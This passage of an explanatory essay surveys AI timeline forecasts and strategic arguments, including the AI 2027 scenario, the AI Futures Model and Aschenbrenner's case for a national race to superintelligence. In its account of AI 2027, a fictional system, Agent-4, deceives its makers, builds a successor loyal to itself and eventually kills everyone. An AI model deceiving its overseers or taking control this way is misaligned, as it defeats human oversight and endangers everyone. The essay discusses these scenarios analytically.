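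Binder's estimate also assumes AI that can do any job a person can, and he says current systems are not close to that. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one. This works for assembly or haulage, but less well if the remaining task needs rare skills or a regulator's approval.

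### A century of decisions

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

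A century of progress compressed into a decade would differ from the original century because people would not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that the events of the last century happened on their actual dates, but that everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Fixed schedules would also slow institutions. In 2020 the US drug regulator met to consider the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. AI advisers could help, but MacAskill expects governments to adopt them more slowly than companies will, because of rules on privacy and procurement.

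The decisions that would pile up in this period include some that MacAskill and Moorhouse call grand challenges, developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. Their list covers:

- AI systems taking control from people
- highly destructive technologies
- extreme concentration of power
- the lock-in of particular values
- AI agents and the moral status of digital minds
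- the governance of space
- new competitive pressures
- damage to people's ability to reason and decide together
- the chance of great and widely shared wealth
- developments that nobody has yet imagined

Concentration of power is a challenge because a loyal automated army and civil service would free a ruler from depending on soldiers and officials, who can now desert even a dictator. A company could also pose this danger if an industrial explosion allowed it to build a military force from scratch before anyone could respond.

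The question of who owns space becomes urgent because an industrial explosion could make space cheap to reach. Sending out ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the sun gives off in a minute. Whoever settled a star system first might be able to defend it indefinitely, so the first division of territory could last. Few governments have considered who should own other star systems, but rules for mining asteroids may soon set precedents.

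MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of these problems could be left to a superintelligent AI, provided it did what people wanted. One is nanotechnology, which would probably come late. Other problems could not wait, because someone could seize power with the help of weaker AI before then, and some agreements are possible only in advance. For example, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of having everything, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. If this is right, people alive now can affect the outcome, which is the part of the thesis Karnofsky was most hesitant about.

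In the online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a critic objected that AI takeover is the default outcome and would prevent the other challenges from arising. Moorhouse replied that the risk of takeover lowers the value of work on those challenges but doesn't eliminate it. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should value that work about 40% as highly as someone who puts it at 1%. The reply fails for anyone close to certain of takeover, as this critic was.

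Although MacAskill predicts rapid progress, he told 80,000 Hours that he would like to slow the intelligence explosion down and that economic growth of around 10% a year seems about right to him.

### Ten thousand years by 2050

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report supplied most of Karnofsky's dates, went further in February 2026. She told 80,000 Hours that there is a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's world differs from that of the hunter-gatherer era. She described this as 10,000 years of progress instead of 25.

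This is a judgement rather than a calculation like MacAskill and Moorhouse's, but it rests on a similar sequence of events. Cotra expects AI to outdo the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. Such systems could direct people to build robots for them. Within perhaps a year or two, AI and robots might do all the work of making more of themselves, from mining raw materials to running chip factories. She is very unsure how hard that last step will be.

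Many people who expect AGI soon do not expect anything like a century of progress in a decade. Cotra recalled a panel in New York where about seven of ten speakers thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to do everything humans can by 2030, and eight thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she questioned some of them, she found they had something much milder in mind than the moderator's definition.

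Cotra thinks that people who mean the same thing by AGI disagree mainly because they extrapolate from different periods of history. Electricity, television and computers all arrived during 150 years of growth at about 2% a year, and none of them visibly raised the rate, so people who start from that period expect growth to continue at its usual pace with AI. Others start from the last 10,000 years, as Karnofsky did, and expect growth to speed up again once machines can replace people. Anyone making that argument now also has to explain how quickly robots and factories could follow the software, which Karnofsky's series largely left open.

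Cotra, who leans towards the faster view, finds that each side can also dismiss the other's arguments. People who expect slow change have heard many predictions of a revolution and assume that any story in which it goes smoothly leaves out the obstacles. Those who expect fast change answer that particular obstacles might keep growth below 1,000% a year, but give no reason to expect it to stay at 2%, or even 10%.

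## Dated scenarios and the dates forecasters gave

In 2021 Karnofsky spread the possible arrival of transformative AI over the rest of the century, which made it hard to say what to do about it. In 2022 he tried a narrower exercise called nearcasting, which Cold Takes describes as asking the main strategic questions about transformative AI while assuming it arrives in a world much like today's.

Karnofsky imagined an AI company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build something like PASTA within a year. They use methods already in use at the time, in which a model attempts many kinds of task and people reward the attempts they approve of. Magma can hold a system back for six months to two years to make it safer without a less careful competitor catching up. Karnofsky asked what Magma should do with that time.

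He did not predict this, though he thought transformative AI within ten years was not out of the question. He chose the case because people would have the least time to react if AI came soon, which made it the most useful to think through beforehand. Other writers soon turned the assumption into a forecast. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 plausible, and in April 2025 a small group published a dated story of how it could happen.

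### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of that story, had also worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. He wrote a similar story in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. His co-author Scott Alexander judges in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right, and lists some exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he expected, the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024, and the wave of AI propaganda he had predicted did not come.

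AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026 OpenBrain's coding agents speed up its research on algorithms by about 50%. By mid-2026 the Chinese government has merged its companies' research and started to gather the country's chips in one place. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. In March OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. By September a successor, Agent-4, outperforms the best human researchers and makes about a year of progress every week.

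Agent-4's goals differ from its makers' goals. OpenBrain's staff find signs that it is deceiving them, someone leaks a memo, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the first of the story's two endings, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing to China. Agent-4 builds a more capable system that is loyal to Agent-4, people come to depend on the new system, and robots build an economy that no longer needs people. According to the summary in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the second ending, the committee stops using Agent-4, and researchers build a successor whose reasoning they can read. People survive and grow rich, but the few who control the AI hold nearly all the power.

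*AI 2027* moves faster than its writers said they expected. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Most of the team still thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely single year. Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true but gives readers something specific to check.

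A scenario that assumes the most likely outcome at every step will also tend to give dates that are too early. Suppose a project has two stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. If the scenario assumes the more likely outcome for each stage, the project takes two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 36%, and the median for the whole project is eleven years.

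### From a story to a simulation

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the separate forecasts behind the scenario with a single simulation. It tracks effective compute, which grows as companies buy chips and improve their software. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks and gets better at what the forecasters call research taste, the judgement to pick experiments worth running. Both speed up software research, which raises effective compute further.

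The first milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Another is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. How quickly TED-AI follows the Automated Coder depends mostly on how fast research taste improves. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that he had set that rate at 2.1 on the model's scale and Kokotajlo had set it at 3.0. Changing only this value in Kokotajlo's version of the model, from 3.0 to 2.1, lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

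The model also requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The forecasters first based this estimate on time horizons, guessing how long a task an Automated Coder would have to complete and projecting when models would reach that length. In its update of 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project conceded that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon amounts to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how much the trend will steepen, and their answers lead to vastly different dates.

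The August update therefore added two more ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The other extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters trust revenue less because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Some readers distrusted it altogether, because sales can grow through wider adoption or generous financing even if the models don't improve.

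All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because the same few people chose the thresholds for all three methods, and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed what they already believed, and Lifland had looked at the results of a simple uplift model before choosing his uplift figures.

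Progress after the Automated Coder is also somewhat slower in the August version, because it allows for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. The forecasters clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company choosing to slow it.

### Working the uplift forecast

The simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians are:

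- coding uplift today: 2, so engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it
- time for (uplift − 1) to double: 5 months
- uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder: 20

The method subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months at five months each. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

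The date is most sensitive to the doubling time. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A doubling time of 7 months would move it to early 2029. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because he deferred to colleagues who sensed that uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied.

The threshold matters less, because raising it from 20 to 40 adds just over one doubling, or about five months. The starting value matters a great deal if it is in fact close to 1. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and from there the same calculation gives almost four years. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, calculated that an eightfold rise in the code researchers produce would make them about 2.8 times as productive if they spend half their time coding and AI does nothing for the other half. Starting from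 2.8 shortens the wait to 17 months, although METR's figure is for research as a whole and Kokotajlo's is for coding.

When the full model uses uplift, it gives earlier dates than the simple sum because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the work. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted the full model's results for Kokotajlo's values as a median of October 2027, with a 10% chance of arrival by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

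Another reader questioned the threshold itself, because an Automated Coder has to be worth more than all the human engineers, and a speed-up does not show that AI can manage without them. Engineers would work 20 times as fast with an AI that did 95% of the work instantly and could not do the other 5%, but a company that fired them would never finish anything. Someone replied in the same discussion that AI is taking over coding gradually and will eventually do all of it, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close it is. That is reasonable if the last tasks resemble the earlier ones, but if they are different in kind, 20-fold uplift could come well before an Automated Coder.

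### How the scenario has fared

Because AI 2027 gave dates, its authors could grade it. In April 2026 they judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at roughly 70% to 90%. For the August grade they dropped some older predictions and estimated uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public, so the two grades are not strictly comparable. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

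An average of this kind can also hide slow progress in uplift, the most important measure because it drives the rest of the story. On the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that in an earlier grading uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for most of the 65%. The reply was that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The August update acknowledges that uplift still lags far behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters now think they overestimated how much AI was helping when the story began. For readers interested in the intelligence explosion, uplift deserves more weight than an average gives it.

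The authors thought their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but they were less happy with the one on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up". As far as they could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or made a priority of acquiring chips. They had been more accurate about China's technical position, putting its best models about six months behind, while an analysis based on the Epoch Capabilities Index suggested about seven. They still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power. They had been too optimistic about security at the American companies, which in the story could by then keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Their biggest numerical error was in the forecast for a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, which had not risen at all.

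### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

For most of 2025, forecasters moved their dates later. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that reasoning models seemed to generalise less than people had hoped, that most users found agents too unreliable, and that the public saw GPT-5 as a flop although it was in line with the trend. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and said they needed another decade. December's AI Futures Model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

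The mood had begun to change by then. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and over December tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave it to finish substantial projects. The best explanation Wiblin could find was more data and computing power. Models had become reliable enough at each step to complete long sequences of steps.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept to the faster recent trend. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three years of a person's work to one. At a doubling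 every four months, that change in judgement alone accounts for about six months of his revision.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) also reports a forecast that soon looked too low. On 14 January, Cotra guessed that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. In early March it fixed an error and lowered the figure to about 12, with a plausible range from 5 to 66. By then Cotra thought her forecast looked too low, and she guessed more than 100 hours by December. She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, and wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out.

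She had also made forecasts for five kinds of less technical task. For each kind, she named an easy task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing in 2026 and a hard one that she gave a 20% chance. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but was still far from being able to organise a wedding. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not raise her estimates for full automation to match, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI.

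In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. He had seen AI do software projects that would take a person months, provided it could easily check its own work. But he also found that its taste and judgement were poor in many fields and were improving more slowly than its other skills, and he thought most AI research requires either judgement or expensive experiments.

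Wiblin moved his own dates about a year earlier. He still thought the mid-2030s quite possible, partly because nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself, or how far training on checkable tasks carries over to messy ones.

The latest revision moves in the same direction. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

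### Comparing the forecasts

The table also includes several forecasts from outside this circle. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, gave his in a personal capacity in March, in a statement that Wiblin quotes. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler model related to the AI Futures Model, with deliberately conservative assumptions. Metaculus is a site where members of the public forecast questions together. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of both groups by the Forecasting Research Institute.

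| Forecaster | Stated in 2026 | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August | Automated Coder (uplift method only) | October 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | August | TED-AI | November 2028 |
| Lifland | April | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| Cotra | spring | AI research parity | early 2030 |
| Cotra | spring | AI production parity | mid-2032 |
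| Greenblatt | spring | AI research parity | early 2031 |
| Christiano | March | transformative AI | none given; finds 1 to 4 years "consistent with existing trends" |
| METR's simpler model | February | more than 99% of AI research automated | late 2032 |
| Metaculus | September | AGI, as Metaculus defines it | February 2033 |
| Superforecasters | April–May | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
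| Experts | April–May | the same | 2050 |

Parity in AI research means that the leading company would do better to fire all its AI researchers than to give up its modern AI, though people might still be useful at that point. Production parity applies the same test to everything that goes into making and running AI, from chip factories to power plants. Different definitions explain some, but not all, of the twenty years between Kokotajlo and the superforecasters. AI could automate coding long before it outdid good lawyers and managers at their whole jobs. But Kokotajlo expects AI to match the best experts at virtually every cognitive task by late 2028, which is at least as demanding as what the superforecasters expect in 2047.

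The forecasters also made different assumptions. For his August figures, Kokotajlo assumed that nobody would slow development down. Greenblatt allowed for ordinary regulation but mostly left out aggressive attempts to hold AI back. The panel's medians are conditional on the milestone arriving this century.

Readers also can't subtract one median from another to find how long the step between them takes. Greenblatt's medians for AI research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, yet he expects the second to follow the first in about 1.75 years if the first comes before 2035. Each stage might take a very long time, and those chances add up and push the later median further out, which is also why scenarios give early dates.

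Someone can also expect rapid research and still doubt that AI will soon run the physical world. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

### What the revisions show

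In January 2026 several newspapers reported the December model as a retreat. The Irish Examiner contrasted the model's new date for autonomous coding, the early 2030s, with 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such reports contained substantial errors. Their medians had already been later than 2027 when they published the scenario. The model's website had also been showing Lifland's dates by default, which were later than Kokotajlo's, so they switched the default to Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo did accept that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his dates had become a little later.

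A more serious criticism is that the method cannot support any date. The blogger titotal had found flaws in the structure of the 2025 model, and some readers concluded that it merely put its makers' beliefs into equations. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this conclusion some support, because they share a model and much of their evidence, yet in April their medians for the Automated Coder were two years apart. Lifland guessed that, apart from the model's inputs, the biggest difference was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents leads.

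Alexander answered that the forecasters follow their calculations, so when they redid them and got different results, they said so (quoted in a wiki entry on the *AI Futures Project*). In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argued that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast and do better to state it openly. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, relies on a guess about how long lawyers will have careers.

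Forecasters can reasonably move their dates in both directions. If the dates always moved the same way, anyone could predict the next change, and the forecaster should already have made it. The size of the changes is more troubling. Between December and April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from about four years away to little more than two. Such a median isn't reliable to within a year or two, as the forecasters' own wide ranges imply. The pivotal-century thesis doesn't require that precision, since even the experts' date of 2050 falls well within the century. The urgent advice that now accompanies the thesis depends on it much more, because a government with two years to prepare has to act differently from one with twenty.

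Governments also partly control how much time they have. In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and three colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation in the form of a scenario. The AI Futures Project introduces it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, people pause AI at about the level of the best human experts, and changes as large as curing most diseases begin only in the late 2030s.

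## The argument for a race to national advantage

Kokotajlo and his colleagues want governments to pause AI before it outgrows human control. By contrast, in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a 165-page series of essays, Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He accepted the argument about automated AI research and added rivalry between states. In his view, the decisive question was which country would build superintelligence first. He now runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the essays' principles, according to Fortune (2026).

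### Counting orders of magnitude

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay, Aschenbrenner finds AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means a system that could fully take over the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year, and the efficiency of algorithms had been growing at about the same rate. Together they multiplied effective compute about tenfold a year.

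GPT-2, released in 2019, could string together a few plausible sentences. GPT-4, released in 2023, outscored most high-school students on their exams. Aschenbrenner estimated that 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude separated the two, and compared the change to a preschooler growing into a smart high-schooler. He expected another three to six by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five. His rates come to about one order of magnitude a year, which gives only four over four years but a little over five counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. He reasoned that a second jump of the same size could produce models that outperform experts with PhDs.

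He also expected large gains from removing models' obvious handicaps, which he calls unhobbling. In mid-2024 a model could usefully think for a few hundred tokens, which he equates to a person thinking for a few minutes. By the same measure, millions of tokens would be like several months of work. Fixes of this kind had already raised scores on METR's tests of agents, where the base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of tasks, the released version 20%, and a version with better training and tools nearly 40%.

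The weakest step in the argument is the comparison with schoolchildren. Researchers can estimate effective compute, but nobody has a scale that shows the gap between a high-schooler and an AI researcher to be the same size as the gap between a preschooler and a high-schooler. Aschenbrenner admits that his error bars are large. He saw a real chance that progress would stall because developers were running out of internet text to train on.

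*From AGI to Superintelligence* calculates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and soon at many times human speed. If a million times more research effort made algorithms improve only ten times as fast, a decade of algorithmic progress, or another five orders of magnitude, would fit into a year.

Aschenbrenner considers the shortage of compute for experiments the most important obstacle. He credits the best version of this objection to a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if more researchers would speed things up so much. The academics may contribute little because they lack chips. On the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, researchers without chips add almost nothing. Aschenbrenner replies that some people already get ten times as much as their colleagues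 out of the same compute, and that AI researchers with better intuitions and fewer bugs should be able to do the same. He allows a couple of years for automating the last, hardest parts of the job and expects superintelligence by the end of the decade.

### The premise about military advantage

So far the argument would apply equally to a world with a single government. *The Free World Must Prevail* makes it about nations by adding the premise that even a short lead in superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage over all the others.

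Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give about the same advantage.

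He thinks such a lead could defeat even nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find submarines that now go undetected, tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. In a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

If a short lead in superintelligence is decisive, the government that builds it first can decide how MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges turn out, including who owns space and which values get locked in. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with obedient robot police could stay in power permanently. If a short lead isn't decisive, several states with superintelligence would have to bargain, and a state that came second would lose a lot but could survive.

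The argument also depends on a rival being able to win. Aschenbrenner thinks China could, because it can make adequate AI chips, added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could steal whatever else it lacked.

### Locked laboratories and a government project

A finished AI model is a large file, and a spy who copies it gets the result of all the spending that produced it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worried at least as much about stolen ideas, some of which a person could explain in an hour. He thought American algorithms might soon help China as much as having ten to a hundred times the computing power. Google DeepMind, which he considered perhaps the most secure of the leading companies, rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where only level 4 offered much hope against the most capable states.

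He recommended data centres with no connection to outside networks, intensive vetting, and secure rooms for all research staff. A single company has little reason to accept this, because a 10% slowdown would help its competitors. But a country that keeps its secrets and works at 90% speed stays ahead of one that has to share everything.

Aschenbrenner thinks only a government could provide such security. In *The Project*, he predicts that some form of government AGI project will begin by 2027 or 2028. It might look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than like nationalisation. The leading companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also argues that it would be better than the alternative, in which a company's chief executive would command the most powerful weapon ever built.

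A large lead would also make the work safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems, while a country two months ahead would probably not risk it. He doubts that a treaty could provide time for such checks. In the 1980s each superpower had thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a government could win outright by cheating. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to establish a clear lead and then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting limits.

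### From the essays to policy

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something similar. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, a much higher bar than Aschenbrenner's automated researcher. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken argued that the United States had to be the first mover. He said the project would need contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

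*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which cites both Aschenbrenner and the commission, argues that a government would have to choose between the speed and the security that Aschenbrenner wants. A project built with parts from existing supply chains might have Chinese sabotage hidden in its data centres, but moving those supply chains to the United States would take years.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They agree that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest, but conclude that a race for it would be self-defeating. A state that expects to be dominated has a strong reason to stop its rival first. It could hack the rival's training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. They call this standoff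 mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think the great powers are already in it. They argue that an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide and would invite an attack. They would rather the United States relied on deterrence, kept dangerous AI away from terrorists, and competed by making AI chips and drones at home.

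Aschenbrenner also predicted a strong incentive to disable enemy data centres before anyone's lead became irreversible. He hoped to remove it by offering China a deal once China knew it would lose, but that is also when China would have most to gain from sabotage. Deterrence has a different problem, because it works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Satellite photographs can show a new data centre being built, but a software intelligence explosion could happen inside an existing one, with no new construction to photograph.

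The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, also aims for American dominance, but largely through wide adoption. It calls for faster construction of data centres and power plants, exports of American AI to allies, and support for openly released models, on the theory that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Aschenbrenner opposed open release of the most advanced systems because he thought it would give superintelligence to China.

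On 12 June 2026 the same administration's Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even foreigners who worked for the company, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to Americans, so it switched off both models worldwide. On 26 June the government allowed a limited group of vetted users to access Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) identifies this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

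The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that it is legally unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a model a question and gets a reply. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, The Express Tribune reported. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026).

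The order supports Aschenbrenner's prediction that officials would intervene once they saw models as a security matter. It fits his plan less well, because he wanted the United States to pool its work with Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies, and the order shut out their citizens along with China's.

### Whether there is a race to win

Critics accuse Aschenbrenner of securitising AI. In international relations, to securitise something is to present it as a threat to survival, which can make extraordinary measures seem justified. *Against Aschenbrenner* compares his essays to some of the most dangerous securitising narratives because they put national security far above other kinds of security. It also faults him for neglecting the option of a pause, and for doubting international cooperation while being too confident that AGI would not lead to nuclear war.

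The greatest worry is that such a narrative could create the race it describes. American officials who believe China is racing might start a secret military project. Chinese officials who learn of it would have good reason to start their own, and both countries would have less time for safety. Aschenbrenner plausibly expects Chinese leaders to notice anyway, once they see trillion-dollar data centres and automated software engineers, but a military project with the declared aim of winning would alarm them more than companies selling software do.

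Some evidence suggests that China's leaders have a different aim. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI rather than to achieve AGI, and are developing everything from chips to applications for that purpose. AI 2027 includes a merged Chinese project in its story, but its authors have seen no sign of one.

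*Two Loops*, which the US-China commission (USCC) published in March 2026, similarly describes how Chinese manufacturers use AI, collect industrial data from it, and use that data to gain further advantages. Open models reduce the computing power these manufacturers need, so American chip controls might not stop them even if the controls held back the training of frontier models. The United States could then reach AGI first and still lose ground in manufacturing.

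None of this refutes Aschenbrenner, who also thought in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had probably not fully grasped the importance of AGI. He was predicting what it would do once it had. Leaders can change their goals quickly, and a secret programme would not appear in public policy. But China's present aims matter to anyone deciding whether to race now. If China isn't racing, the United States has more time, and Aschenbrenner's argument implies that it should use some of it on safety.

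China's distance from the frontier also affects whether a lead would be decisive. At ten times the normal pace of progress, China's lag of about seven months would put it about six years behind in military technology. In the Gulf War, the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. The drones and interceptors would also take time to build. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that the leader might not need them, because superhuman hacking could disable a less advanced military. But the hacking would have to disable nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, and no government could safely test it beforehand.

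Security experts disagree about the effects of AGI as well as the size of the lead. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. In the second case, developing AGI first would protect a country much less.

A government must also be able to control what it builds. Aschenbrenner calls this an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and accepts that failure could easily be catastrophic. In the AI 2027 ending where the committee refuses to slow down, neither country wins. A two-year lead would help only if the government was willing to use it up by stopping to work on safety, which would be hard for officials who had started the project out of fear of China.

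### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner gave dates for many of his predictions, and those about construction have been fairly accurate. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he expected the largest training cluster to draw about one gigawatt by around 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2, the largest in operation in September, at 946 megawatts for its computers alone.

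| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster draws about 1 gigawatt | around 2026 | held |
| AI investment doubles yearly from about $150 billion in 2024 | 2026 | on pace in 2025, when four companies planned about $320 billion of capital spending |
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | held in mathematics, where AI has proved long-standing open problems |
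| One large technology company sells AI at a rate of $100 billion a year | mid-2026 | behind pace in 2025 |
| Key breakthroughs leak to China | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | unknown |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher | 2027 | open |
| Government AGI project | 2027–28 | open |

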